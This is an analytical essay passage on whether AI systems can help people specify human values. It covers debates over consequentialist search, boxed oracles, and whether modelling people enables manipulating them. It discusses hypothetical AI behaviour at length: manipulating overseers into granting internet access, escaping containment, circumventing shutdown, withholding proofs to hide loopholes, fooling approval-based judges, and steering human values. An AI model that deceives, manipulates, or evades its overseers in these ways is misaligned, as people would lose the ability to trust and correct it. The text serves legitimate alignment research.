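The replies about what a system wants do little to support the claim that only a very capable system can help people specify values, because they concern motive and treat knowledge of values as the easy part. Yudkowsky was speaking of superintelligences, so he could consistently hold that weaker systems would lack the knowledge. But GPT-4 was far from superintelligent. Barnett quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, who admits that neither of them had predicted AI would handle language this well before it could match people in general science. Barnett suspects they thought specification so hard because they expected machines to understand language only just before becoming as capable as people, too late for anyone to use the skill. The skill came early, which is good news for a proposal that relies on weak helpers.

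Other critics in the discussion did address capability. They granted that GPT-4 can correctly advise calling an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. But they said the hard part of specifying values is picking out goals that stay good when something pursues them with great force, and that people's answers to everyday dilemmas don't contain that information. As a test, one of them proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines ought to do, and seeing whether it produces anything like coherent extrapolated volition. In 2023 he did not expect the next generation of models to pass.

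The test is demanding, since very few people came up with such ideas either. The same critic thought that sufficiently careful people could find an adequate indirect specification, leaving aside how to put it in a form that a superintelligence could use. If he is right, a helper only has to make careful people more careful, for example by finding cases they forgot, and doesn't have to pass his test.

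### Drafting and testing a constitution

A constitution in this sense is a text that tells an AI system how to behave. In Anthropic's early method, a language model compared possible responses using a principle, such as to choose the response that is "as harmless and ethical as possible". Anthropic then used those comparisons to train a model to behave accordingly. Nobody had to define "ethical", because the model had learned how people use the word from a huge amount of human writing, so a short text could refer to something very complicated.

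Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is much longer, at about 22,000 words. It gives reasons for many of its rules, which should help a capable model extend them to cases Anthropic's staff never considered. Training involves so much data that models do much of the work of applying the constitution. As Leike points out, a democratic process could write a constitution but could not judge every example that developers use to train a model on it.

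Models can also look for flaws in a draft. In 2026 a writer published a draft constitution that based an AI's aims on the evolutionary success of the human species. A reader objected that an AI might make everyone immortal and sterile, persuade them that they needed its help to have children, and then produce a new generation whose preferences were easier to satisfy. The writer answered that his text clearly ruled this out. The reader then gave the draft to Claude, which agreed that it ruled out the coercive version but described a slower one that it allowed, in which nobody is lied to or forced to do anything. Parents ask an AI to help them choose embryos, one family at a time. The AI recommends embryos with traits it rates as improvements, and after three or four generations the population is less aggressive and easier for an AI to work with.

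The writer replied that this was starting to sound acceptable, because people would be choosing to improve their own emotional intelligence. He still worried about any AI that changes the values it is supposed to follow, and said he had no solution.

In a short conversation, an ordinary commercial model found a consequence that the writer had not addressed. The man with the Outcome Pump needed this kind of help when he forgot to rule out an explosion. This is only one exchange, though, and a model that finds one gap may miss many others. Claude also could not settle whether the consequence was a flaw, and two people who had thought hard about the draft disagreed about it. A better search for gaps would find more such cases without resolving the disagreement.

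### Conflicts that take philosophy to resolve

Disagreements like this one call for philosophical competence, the ability to tell good reasons for changing one's values from bad ones. Leike's simulated citizens would need to be better informed and more intelligent to answer some complicated questions well. But people's values also tend to change as they get more education and learn to think more critically. Developers would have to decide which of these changes count as learning and which mean that the simulation no longer represents the person. The same question arises for coherent extrapolated volition, which depends on what people would want if they "knew more".

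Dale and Saad take their hard case from evolutionary debunking arguments. According to these arguments, evolution shaped people's moral beliefs because the beliefs helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, which is no reason to think the beliefs are true. Someone who accepts such an argument might give up a large part of ordinary morality. Suppose a simulated citizen reads one and stops believing that parents have special duties to their children. She may have seen through a prejudice or fallen for a clever mistake. A system that always resisted such arguments would have defended many past moral errors, but one that always accepted them could end up abandoning almost any moral belief. Dale and Saad conclude that an approach to alignment isn't complete until it can handle arguments of this kind.

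Long reflection also multiplies small errors. One of Barnett's critics warned that subtle flaws in a model's picture of how people reflect could add up to very different conclusions. Suppose that at each step of an argument a simulated person makes the same choice as the real one 99% of the time, and that one wrong choice spoils everything after it. The chance of getting through 100 steps without a wrong choice is then

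$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

People do correct their earlier mistakes, so the real odds may be better. But a developer who found the model 99% accurate in short discussions would have learned little about what it would conclude after a long one.

Nobody has a good measure of this competence, and the existing measures are of other things. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx built DeliberationBench, which compares how language models shift people's opinions with the shifts in Deliberative Polls, structured events at which members of the public discuss an issue. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading models, which substantially influenced their opinions. The benchmark can test whether opinions move as they would after a well-run discussion, but not whether they move towards the truth. The Habermas Machine's score depends on people's approval, which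 is even weaker evidence of whether a conclusion is right. In mathematics, a checker can confirm a proof that no person had thought of. Philosophers have no such checker, and often disagree about whether an argument works even after studying it for decades.

One participant in the Barnett discussion guessed that working out people's values on reflection is about as hard as having original ideas in science and engineering, and far beyond GPT-4. AI systems have improved a great deal at science since 2023, so the remark about GPT-4 is out of date, but the comparison with science still supports the critics of bounded amplification. If the comparison is right, a system that could work out these values would be as capable as a good researcher, and probably much more capable than it would need to be to summarise opinions or check a draft.

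Leike's principle is that AI should do as much of the intellectual work as possible, while people concentrate on supplying the values. An assistant could set out the debunking argument, list the beliefs it would undermine and find the best published replies, then leave people to judge whether the argument succeeds. This would require much less philosophical competence than judging the argument itself, though a person who relies on a poor selection of arguments may judge badly without noticing.

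### When a far stronger system optimises for the specification

A specification can agree with human judgment nearly everywhere and still fail when a powerful system acts on it. Suppose that it misjudges one possible outcome in 1,000, and rates something terrible as excellent. The chance that a system meets at least one such outcome depends on how many it considers. If $N$ is the number of options and each carries the same independent risk, the chance is

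$$1 - 0.999^{N}$$

If a specification misjudges one outcome in 1,000, the chance that a set of ten options includes a misjudged one is about 1%. With the Habermas Machine's 32 drafts it is about 3%, and people read the winning draft anyway. With 1,000 options it rises to 63%. A stronger system that considers a million options under the same specification will find about 1,000 misjudged outcomes, and it may well choose one of them because it is looking for the highest rating.

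This is why the two sides in the Barnett dispute could both be right about GPT-4. A specification about as good as an ordinary person's judgment may be fine for a system that considers a few familiar options, but useless for one that considers millions of unfamiliar ones. Barnett argues that demanding more than human-level judgment is unreasonable, and he points out that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about capturing the judgments that "you would make". His critics answer that they want a specification that works for outcomes people can't easily approve or reject, and that this is not a demand for a superhuman ethicist.

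Nobody has produced such a specification, so nobody knows how much ability it takes. It may take a lot, because anyone checking the text has to think of the outcomes that a stronger system would find, and the best way to do that may be to have a system about as strong look for them. If so, progress on this job requires a very capable system almost by definition.

The alternative is to demand less of the stronger system. It could search less widely, avoid large side effects and let people correct it, a property researchers call corrigibility. One person who replied to Barnett recommended goals like these for advanced AI over a model's picture of human morality, adding that language models won't have learned them from human writing because people don't live by them. Another participant disagreed, arguing that models can learn these ideas because people write about them. On either view, people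 would be specifying a restraint, which is a much smaller task than specifying human values as a whole.

### Whether anyone needs a final specification

Some people go further and argue that nobody should try to finish a specification before building advanced AI. Robert Wiblin's interview on "viatopia" gives one version of this view. Nobody yet knows what an ideal future would be, so philosophers' utopias soon look like nightmares. Fixing obvious problems one at a time risks missing a threat to everyone's survival. Viatopia is an alternative to both approaches, a state from which society can steer itself towards something truly good.

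In a more detailed version, people specify the conditions under which moral thinking can continue. The AI has to protect the people who are alive now, a minimum of welfare for them, and the institutions through which they argue and change their minds. Within those limits it keeps many moral views in play and gives each a weight. It changes the weights only as far as new evidence or experience requires. If $q_i$ is the present weight of view $i$, the AI chooses new weights $p_i$ that satisfy the new evidence and make

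$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

as small as possible. This sum measures how far the new weights are from the old ones. Suppose that three views have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that people become convinced the third deserves 30%. The rule then gives the others about 44% and 26%. They keep their old ratio of five to three, since nobody has learned anything about which of those two is better.

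The rule is easy to state, but applying it requires deciding what counts as moral evidence and how much weight each view should start with, which are also philosophical questions. They are less urgent than in a final specification, because if the AI gives a view too little weight, people can still argue for it later. Philosophical competence, which nobody can measure, is therefore no longer a condition for starting. People and their successors can keep supplying it themselves, with whatever help they come to trust.

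On this view, the remaining jobs look much more like those AI systems already do. People have to say which conditions matter to them, agree on a text and search it for gaps. Chinchilla could help a small group find wording they accepted, and Claude could find a consequence that a draft's writer had not addressed. These uses were small, informal or experimental, and the Habermas Machine has never mediated among people who disagree about the future of humanity. Still, they count against the claim that a system must be almost capable enough to be dangerous before it can give useful help.

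A smaller specification still has to work when a stronger system tries to satisfy it. The constraints contain some moral content, and a word like "institution" or "choice" leaves room for mistakes just as "far from the centre of the building" did. In the scenario Claude described, everyone lives, the institutions carry on and each family makes a free choice, but people's values drift towards whatever suits the AI. A set of conditions meant to keep moral thinking going could permit that outcome. So leaving the specification unfinished greatly reduces the philosophy people have to get right in advance, but it reduces the need for precision less. The precision required depends on how strong the next system is and whether people can still correct it.

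## Whether the reasoning that solves the problem is itself dangerous

The hardest tasks in value specification are settling conflicts between values and writing a description of human values that still works when a far stronger system acts on it. People have not managed either without help. Critics think any AI that could do these tasks would be dangerous, whatever its developers built it for. They argue that problems this hard can be solved only by a general, goal-directed search through possible plans, and that an AI could use the same search to take power.

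Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky debated this in a series of online conversations in September 2021. Ngo expected AIs to far surpass people at understanding the world, and at alignment research, before they far surpassed people at seeking power. Yudkowsky thought these abilities had too much in common for that to happen.

### Consequentialist reasoning

Yudkowsky calls the dangerous kind of search "consequentialist". He doesn't mean the moral theory of that name, which judges actions by their results. He means choosing actions because of the results they are likely to have. Such a search needs a set of possible actions, a way to predict the result of each, and a way to score the results. If $a$ is an action, $f(a)$ its predicted result and $S$ the score, the search looks for

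$$a^* = \arg\max_a S(f(a))$$

which is the action whose predicted result scores highest.

An assistant could improve a draft specification this way. The actions are possible clauses, $f$ predicts how a stronger AI would behave under each one, and $S$ measures how much people would approve of that behavior. But if the actions are emails to an overseer, and $S$ is the chance that he connects the assistant to the internet, the same method searches for ways to manipulate him.

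Yudkowsky recognises consequentialist reasoning by its ability to keep producing the same result as conditions change. A person can find food even after moving somewhere quite different, and a cat can catch mice in many different rooms. The part of the cat's brain that recognises a mouse probably does little searching, but the whole cat does something close to searching, partly because each success or failure changes how it hunts next time. People also imagine several plans and compare them. Yudkowsky counts all of this as consequentialist to some degree, so an AI could be consequentialist without having wishes or feelings.

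His most extreme example is a faulty time machine with no mind, much like the Outcome Pump, that gives whatever output will lead to more paperclips. If its builders' deaths would lead to more paperclips, it would give an output that killed them. He concludes that a strong enough search is dangerous however it works inside, because the options it searches include harmful ones.

### From a hard problem to a dangerous system

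Yudkowsky made the argument about alignment research and advanced engineering. Applied to values, it has five steps:

1. People have failed to specify their values, so a good specification must be hard to find among all the possible ones.
2. An AI that finds one must be searching powerfully.
3. The first AI that searches so powerfully will use a general method, because training will come across one of those before it finds a separate trick for every subproblem.
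4. A general method also works on the problem of deceiving or overpowering people.
5. Training does not ensure that the AI aims its search at what people want.

Ngo looked for ways to get the useful search without the danger. He asked about an AI that writes plans but never carries them out, and then about one that plans only for imaginary situations. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner might be somewhat safer. But he argued that its developers could make it plan for the real world with a single line of code, and that a plan that corrupts its readers in an imaginary laboratory might also corrupt them in a real one.

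Ngo then suggested training an AI to spend 99% of its thought on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI was designing molecular machines, 1% of its thought would be plenty to work out how to kill its operators. He also doubted that the AI would divide its thoughts as Ngo did. A person sees making paperclips and deceiving a colleague as different activities, but an AI searching for ways to get more paperclips would treat both as actions that might produce them.

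Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who moderated the debate, compared a plan that works to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target. The plan has to refocus the beam when fog scatters it and redirect it when mirrors deflect it. Shutting the AI down is like fog, and changing its goal is like a mirror. A plan that gets past every other obstacle will get past these too, unless someone makes an exception for them. Researchers at the institute had tried for years to find a natural way to make such an exception, and failed.

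The comparison fits a plan to change the world better than an answer to a question about values, because the answer doesn't have to stay on course against opposition. Ngo distinguished having problem-solving skills from using them to choose actions that achieve one's goals. An AI might search through arguments for the best answer without searching for ways to make people accept it. Yudkowsky thinks having such skills is very close to using them this way. So for questions about values, the argument depends less on what the AI is doing than on how easily its methods carry over to other tasks.

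### Which steps have support

People's failure to agree on values does not show that the answer takes a hard search to find. Yudkowsky's examples come from engineering, where a good design may exist that nobody has found. He joked that he could easily write a safe program that outputs a plan to save the world, by having it print a message telling Ngo to save it. That plan is worthless because it took no work to find. But people may have failed to agree on values because they want different things, or because no single answer is right. In that case a more powerful search would not settle the disagreement, and the argument has not shown that progress requires one.

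Yudkowsky argues, mostly by analogy, that training will produce a general method. Natural selection rewarded people for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants, which it had never rewarded. People have a brain region for vision but none for designing cars. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that AIs would need separate training for many subjects, but OpenAI's GPT-3 language model later handled a wide range of them. Yudkowsky's more general reason is that hard problems contain many subproblems, which are easier to solve with methods that fit together and carry over from one to another than with a new method for each.

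These examples show that abilities can spread well beyond what produced them, but not how far they spread or at what level of skill. The human case may also be unusual. Ngo pointed out that genes pass on very little knowledge, so each person has to relearn what their parents knew, which favours general learners. An AI's training doesn't have this restriction. Yudkowsky accepted the point.

Yudkowsky also admitted that he might not be able to explain how he knew that an AI would gain the useful and dangerous skills together. He thought people needed to work through exercises to see it, and he hadn't managed to devise them. In a later comment, he gave a different reason for holding back: a correct list of what AI still lacked would help people build it. So readers have his conclusion and his analogies, but not the detailed theory that he says supports them. Ngo asked what the theory had predicted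 in advance, hoping to learn whether it was a precise concept or a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky answered that this was the wrong test because the theory was more like probability theory than like Newton's theory of gravity.

Yudkowsky warned Ngo that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will think them easier to separate than they are. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example of someone who had never heard of eyes or ears and assumed that any thinking being must both see and hear. Ignorance about how intelligence works therefore doesn't support either side.

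He insisted throughout that he was describing what happens by default. He thought a developer who understood minds well enough could build almost any combination of abilities, but that someone would build a dangerous AI by easier methods before anyone reached that understanding.

### Why values and agents might be a special case

When Ngo proposed alignment research as a useful task for AI, Yudkowsky said it was more dangerous than designing molecular machines, because it would need an AI that could write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought that making a first use of powerful AI workable would mostly mean keeping the AI away from subjects close to dangerous inventions. But an AI that helps specify human values can't avoid reasoning about people.

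Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed why an AI that does scientific research would be more dangerous than one that proves theorems. A computer can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result, so the AI's output has to persuade them. Scientists form hypotheses about the real world, which a pure mathematician never has to represent. They also design experiments, which means planning actions for their effects. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that only studied data others had collected might be less dangerous than one that ran experiments.

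An AI that helps specify human values has to describe real people and have people judge the result. Its developers decide whether it also runs experiments. It could work entirely from existing records, such as the deliberations that Leike wants to collect. But if it interviews people and chooses each question to learn as much as possible from the answer, it is experimenting on them.

Some critics add that alignment is more dangerous for an AI to work on than other sciences because of its subject matter. They say most of the work is reasoning about agents that build other agents, some of which may deceive their makers, rather than proving difficult statements. An AI can't design a defence against deception without understanding how deception works. When an AI helps specify values, this applies most clearly to a text that a far stronger system will optimise for, because the helper has to imagine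 a system that obeys every clause but defeats their purpose. Claude did this on a small scale when it criticised a draft by describing how parents' free choices of embryos could slowly make a population easier for an AI to work with. The criticism was useful, but it also outlined how an AI might reshape humanity without breaking the rules.

The easier jobs, such as summarising a debate, need no theory of deceptive agents.

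### The provability oracle

If the danger comes from powerful search, one response is to allow the search but restrict its output. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes this idea to its limit in a dialogue where Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice proposes sealing it in a chamber on the Moon with only a radio link, and Bob suggests that it might affect the radio signal in some way nobody has thought of. She then proposes running it inside three layers of simulation and telling it nothing about its hardware or about people, but he says it could work out a great deal from its own code. Finally, she limits its answers to a few bits and asks it only which of two policies is better. Bob points out that a hostile AI could still use those answers to steer people towards the worse policy.

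In Alice's final design, nobody has to trust the AI. People choose a mathematical statement in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation for most of mathematics. A simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the checker. Nobody reads the proof, so it can't persuade anyone. A hostile AI could refuse to prove a true statement, but it couldn't get a false one past the checker. Bob agrees that this might work.

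Bob then calls the theorem-proving oracle useless because, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he is a researcher, most of the work is thinking up theorems rather than proving them. He says that if researchers had always had the oracle, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but his own would be ahead by only a week or a month. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems too, perhaps including the outline of a safe design. Bob objects that the AI could hide a trap in the outline, so Alice would be giving it back the influence over people that her restrictions were meant to remove.

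Bob's estimate is one researcher's untested impression of a small field, but Yudkowsky, speaking for himself, took much the same view. He told Ngo that an AI might become superhuman at formal proof without pursuing goals in the world. He knew of no proof that could save the world, but said that if there were one, finding it should immediately become the main line of research.

### Putting value questions to the oracle

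The oracle can help with values only where people can turn a question into a formal statement, which is sometimes possible. Around 1950, for example, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The oracle could settle similar questions about how to combine the values of people who disagree.

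The oracle could also look for loopholes. According to a comment on Arbital's page, it is roughly equivalent to a program that determines whether any combination of yes-or-no facts meets a given set of conditions. Suppose people describe the situations a draft covers with 40 such facts. That makes $2^{40}$ possible situations, about 1.1 trillion, which is too many to read. People can ask whether any of them satisfies every clause and still leaves somebody dead. If so, they ask whether the first fact is true in any such situation, fix that fact as true or false according to the answer, and repeat with the next fact. After 41 questions they have a complete example of the loophole.

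The procedure assumes that the AI always tries its best. A hostile AI could withhold proofs to hide a loophole or to influence which loophole people found. But it could not make people accept a false example, because they could check the finished example against the draft themselves.

The bigger difficulty is choosing the 40 facts. The man with the Outcome Pump would have discovered the problem with his rule only if his list had included whether his mother was alive and he had thought to ask about it. Deciding what belongs on the list, and which combinations are bad, is most of the work of specifying values, so Bob's complaint about theorems applies here too, though less completely. A draft can also fail because well-understood clauses combine in unexpected ways. The oracle would be very good at finding those failures, so it offers a safe way to do a small part of the task.

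### Why Yudkowsky denies that a weak AI could act decisively

Bob has such a high standard for usefulness because he wants an AI that can carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, in the best case, only a few developers would have advanced AI for between three months and two years. After that, too many people could build an AI that destroyed the world. The first developers would have to use theirs to prevent this. To illustrate how much power he thought that would take, he described self-replicating molecular machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip AI systems run on. He said the act he had in mind was different but would take about as much power.

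He couldn't think of anything that an AI barely smarter than a person could do to change the situation, except build an aligned superintelligence, which it could do safely only if it was already fully aligned. He reasoned that if slightly more intelligence than usual was enough, he could gather the smartest people alive and have them do it.

Ngo suggested two acts that might need less power. An AI could help monitor all advanced AI projects, so that the United States and China could work on a joint one without suspecting each other of racing ahead in secret. Or it could produce arguments and demonstrations that frightened world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky thought governments would never accept monitoring strict enough to work. He counted arguments powerful enough to move world leaders as superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align. He thus rejected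 the suggestions partly because he had a low opinion of governments, and Ngo chose not to pursue that part of the disagreement.

Even a perfect specification of human values would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, so it would fail Yudkowsky's test no matter how capable its author was. People who have failed at a task may also have lacked time rather than intelligence. The kidney allocation rules took years of consultation, and many copies of an assistant no smarter than the committee members might have made that process much shorter.

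### The record of narrow systems

After the debate, Ngo wrote out his own case, which he and Yudkowsky discussed in comments. He began with grand challenges that AI had already met. A program that was useless for almost anything else mastered chess, which many people had once thought of as the height of human reasoning. Go needed more flexible learning, yet the programs that beat people at it couldn't do other tasks. Ngo made the same point about the video games StarCraft and Dota and about protein folding. Each time, a system succeeded with much less generality than people had expected it to need. He thought this would continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

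Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He readily accepted that an AI might prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, before any catastrophe, but he called designing molecular machines a different order of problem. He conceded, though, that he could not have predicted in 2008 that a system with less than human generality would solve protein folding. He said people might be able to design molecular machines safely with a successor to AlphaFold if the task turned out to need no new kind of thinking. He thought this unlikely, but among the more plausible lucky surprises.

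The record Ngo cites is good evidence against the claim that hard problems always require a general mind, but weaker evidence that a narrow system could specify human values. A game of Go has a winner, and researchers can measure a protein's shape, so developers could give a narrow system many attempts and score each one reliably. For values, they have only people's approval to use as a score, as with the Habermas Machine, so they can't build a narrow specialist the same way.

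Ngo also argued that generality grows by degrees. To memorise more patterns, a system has to represent them more abstractly, and if the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of the world. He admitted that he came to this view only after seeing the GPT models succeed. He expected Yudkowsky to answer with the sudden gap between chimpanzees and people, but the two species have very similar brains and diverged too recently for a major change in how brains reason. Ngo thought chimpanzees had a good deal of general intelligence but lacked the small adaptations and the culture that would have directed it towards useful skills. AIs learn from human culture from the beginning, so they should not make the same sudden jump later.

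A gradual rise would help people who want to stop at a limit, because they would see the danger coming. But Beth Barnes, who commented on a draft, doubted that chimpanzees were a good guide. She thought predicting the world might have much more in common with influencing it than surviving among chimpanzees has with doing science.

Ngo also suggested keeping an AI narrow by training it on tasks lasting hours or days, so that it reasoned very well over short periods but lost track of its purpose over a month. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI's attention was a sensible precaution, but not a sufficient one, because a system may be able to do more than it was trained to do. His example was Transformer-XL, a language model that learned from passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then coped with about 4,000. He would not have been surprised by another factor of ten.

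### Shah's doubts

In a November 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that plans with a large impact require consequentialist reasoning and that this makes the plans frightening. But he expected AI's rules of thumb to gradually become less shallow, and thought Yudkowsky expected a much sharper change. Shah thought AIs might do valuable alignment research while their plans were still too simple to trick the people carrying them out.

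Yudkowsky compared a safely weak system that does world-saving work to water that isn't wet. When he asked for concrete examples, Shah described assistants that label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, rewrite a network as a readable program, or search for inputs that make another AI misbehave. Yudkowsky objected that these tools would not be enough, rather than that they were too dangerous. He said they had always been part of the plan, but researchers might get better evidence that an AI was planning to kill them and still have no way to stop it from planning this.

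The disagreement over these examples was about usefulness. An assistant that searches for cases where a draft specification gives a bad answer is much like Shah's assistant that searches for bad inputs. It might improve the draft considerably even if it couldn't save the world.

Shah then asked why human scientists don't try to take over the world, if goal-directed reasoning is what makes science possible. Yudkowsky replied that most people are not clever enough to have the option, that societies with better engineering did conquer large parts of the world, and that sufficiently clever people do form ambitions on that scale. Shah thought this overlooked that a scientist can set herself the goal of predicting a planet's orbit without caring about it above everything else. If she does want power, in his view, the desire comes from her other goals.

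He then said that part of the argument was circular. When he asked why an AI would have bad goals, people often told him how a capable AI with bad goals would behave. An earlier exchange supports his complaint. Shah had asked whether a very intelligent person could write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and left the aliens free to correct it. Soares said he would be able to, but wouldn't want to. That suggests the danger depends on the planner's motives as well as its power.

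Yudkowsky returned to the question in February 2022 and gave separate reasons to expect an AI to have bad goals. Training selects for behaviour, and an AI could behave well in training because of goals only loosely connected with what its developers wanted. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but some of those descendants built Moon rockets without caring whether this would help them have more children. He expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much further than its good behaviour does.

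His other reason concerns learning values from human feedback. People make systematic errors when they rate outcomes, for example by treating losses differently from equal gains. An AI that learned exactly what produces their ratings would learn those errors too. It could also discover that manipulating the raters earns high ratings, and count this as success. More accurate learning would not fix this, because the errors are part of what the AI is learning. He had no reliable method for recovering people's true values from such ratings.

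Both reasons are substantial, but they concern an AI's aims rather than its reasoning. Someone could accept all of Yudkowsky's claims about powerful search and still think developers have a fair chance of directing it toward good goals, which is roughly Shah's view.

### Mathematics before deception

Another reply starts from the possibility that an AI's abilities might all rise together. People didn't evolve to do mathematics, but their ancestors spent a very long time trying not to be fooled by each other. An AI that improved evenly at everything should therefore pass people at mathematics long before it could reliably deceive them. In the meantime, people could ask it for an alignment textbook containing as much work as ten of the best mathematicians could do in 20 years, and have experts check the proofs.

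Suppose that, on a common scale with invented numbers, the best human mathematicians are at 40 and trained overseers can resist deception up to 70. An AI whose mathematics and deception improve at the same rate would overtake the mathematicians at 40 but couldn't fool the overseers until 70, so it would be both useful and safe between those points. In the earlier example, an AI whose deception kept pace with its value reasoning had no such range. Here the range is wide because people are so poor at mathematics that an AI doesn't need to be very capable to help them.

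One objection is that people fall for crude tricks every day. Defenders answer that people would be far easier to fool without their evolutionary history. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the threshold for fooling them is high enough. The same history also gave people much practice at deceiving, and Yudkowsky thinks competition to outwit others was an important part of what made human intelligence general. Some participants in the discussion also assumed that AI would improve evenly, but nobody showed that it would, and others doubted it.

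The argument is also much less helpful for values than for mathematics. People's ancestors had to judge who was lying, but also who was fair, who deserved help and what others wanted. If long practice made people hard to fool, it should also have made them hard to beat at judging values. If human skill at judging values is set at 65 on the same scale, the gap shrinks from 30 points to five. The gap might be wider for questions that no ancestor faced, such as how to weigh the interests of people who will live in a thousand years. An AI can also be useful without surpassing anyone, as with Leike's simulated citizens, which only have to match real people at a much lower cost.

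### Whether secure designs need a mind practised in attack

Critics of the textbook idea point out that a design for a safe AI also has to be secure, since an AI that outsiders can hack won't stay safe. Whoever writes the design needs what the security expert Bruce Schneier called the security mindset, the habit of asking how to break a system instead of imagining how it could succeed. The critics say that an AI with a superhuman security mindset will also be superhuman at deception. On this view, an AI can't become able to work out the mathematics in the textbook much before it becomes able to deceive.

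Defenders reply that they would first ask for an aligned design, build it, and then have the resulting AI quickly write a secure version, though the insecure one would be exposed in the meantime. They also argue that breaking systems and fooling people are different skills, since someone can be excellent at the mathematics of security and have little of the social knowledge that deception requires. Finally, they argue that an AI slightly better than people at deception might still fail, because its overseers could reset it, ask it again and compare its answers, which can't be done with a human liar.

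Specifying values requires some of the same adversarial thinking, but the helper looks for weaknesses in a text rather than in a person. To see that "farther from the centre of the building" permits an explosion, it has to think about gas mains, but it doesn't need to be good at lying to the man who wrote the rule. The embryo loophole is different because it works through what parents can be led to choose. To find loopholes like that, a helper has to understand how people come to want things, and it could use that understanding to influence what the readers of its report want.

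## Whether understanding people's values means being able to manipulate them

An assistant that helps specify human values has to predict what people will approve of, what they will regret and which arguments will change their minds. Anyone who wanted to manipulate those people would need the same predictions. This gives critics another reason to think a useful assistant must be dangerous, one that doesn't depend on powerful search. The concern applies more to specifying values than to most other work, because an assistant can't describe what people care about without knowing them well.

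In the example with invented scores, this is the claim that $w$, the danger that each point of value reasoning adds directly, is large.

### Preferences and the procedures that stand in for them

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, then researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute respectively, set out the argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean both what a system learns about people's preferences from what they say, do or approve of, and a system's imitation of other parts of human thinking.

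Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences from procedures for evaluating them. Actual preferences are what people want on reflection, which they may not fully know themselves. An evaluation procedure is a stand-in, such as whether someone with limited time and information approves of a proposal. Coherent extrapolated volition is an attempt to describe actual preferences, while the Habermas Machine models an evaluation procedure when it predicts how people will rank its drafts. Kumar and Garrabrant class all human models as models of evaluation procedures, because approval and behaviour are what a system can learn from.

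They worry that a system will fit the procedure so closely that it no longer follows the preferences, as GPT-4o did when it learned to flatter. Their example is an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its developers run it on data from imaginary cities, and then on stranger data. The designs look sensible and come with good arguments. Whether the developers should now build one depends partly on how much the AI knows about people. A design that looks good probably is good if the AI knows about trains and traffic but not about what impresses planners. If it knows that too, the design may look good only because the AI knows how to impress them.

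Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student preparing for a test. If she studies the subject, her mark is good evidence of how well she knows it. If she studies past papers instead, her mark goes up too, but it becomes weaker evidence of what she knows.

### What approval is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much weaker the evidence can get. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals for a specification, 100 of them are good, and human judges approve 90 of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the judges, perhaps 10% of the 900 bad proposals happen to look good to them, so they approve another 90. Half of the approved proposals are then good.

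Now suppose the AI has a detailed model of the judges, and 60% of its bad proposals look good to them. The judges approve 540 bad proposals along with the same 90 good ones, so an approved proposal has only about a 14% chance of being good. In general, if $g$ is the share of proposals that are good, $t$ the share of good ones that look good, and $f$ the share of bad ones that look good, then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{gt}{gt + (1-g)f}$$

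The judges are just as good at recognising a good proposal as they were before. The AI can fool them without intending to, because if developers train it on approval, they weed out bad proposals that look bad and reward bad ones that look good.

The calculation so far ignores that a human model should also help the AI write better proposals. With $f$ at 60%, the share of good proposals would have to rise from 10% to 40% for an approved proposal to again have a 50% chance of being good. So a human model that makes the AI four times as likely to write a good proposal only offsets the damage it does to the judges' evidence. If it helps more than that, an approved proposal is more likely to be good than before, and people also have many more good proposals to choose from.

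Another way to repair the evidence is to add a check that the AI hasn't modelled, which Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. Suppose such a check passes 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones. Of the 630 approved proposals, it would keep 81 good ones and 54 bad ones, raising the chance that a remaining proposal is good to 60%. Engineers could check a transit system by measuring how many trains the design can run in an hour, but nearly every available check on a value specification is some person's judgment, and an AI that learned from human writing in general has a model of the new judges as well as the old ones.

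Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even an AI without a human model can be selected for producing designs that fool people, because people revise the system until its designs look right. They consider this selection weaker because it happens only when someone revises the system. An AI that models its judges can select for answers that fool them every time it compares two possible answers.

### In what sense the two are close

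Kumar and Garrabrant also write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." The earlier description of search, with its prediction $f$ and score $S$, helps make this precise. Let $a$ be a text that the assistant shows someone, and $f(a)$ the assistant's prediction of what that person will then think. An honest assistant gives high scores to texts that leave the person better informed, while a manipulative one gives them to texts that leave the person agreeing with it. Both use the same $f$, which is the hard part to build, and differ only in $S$.

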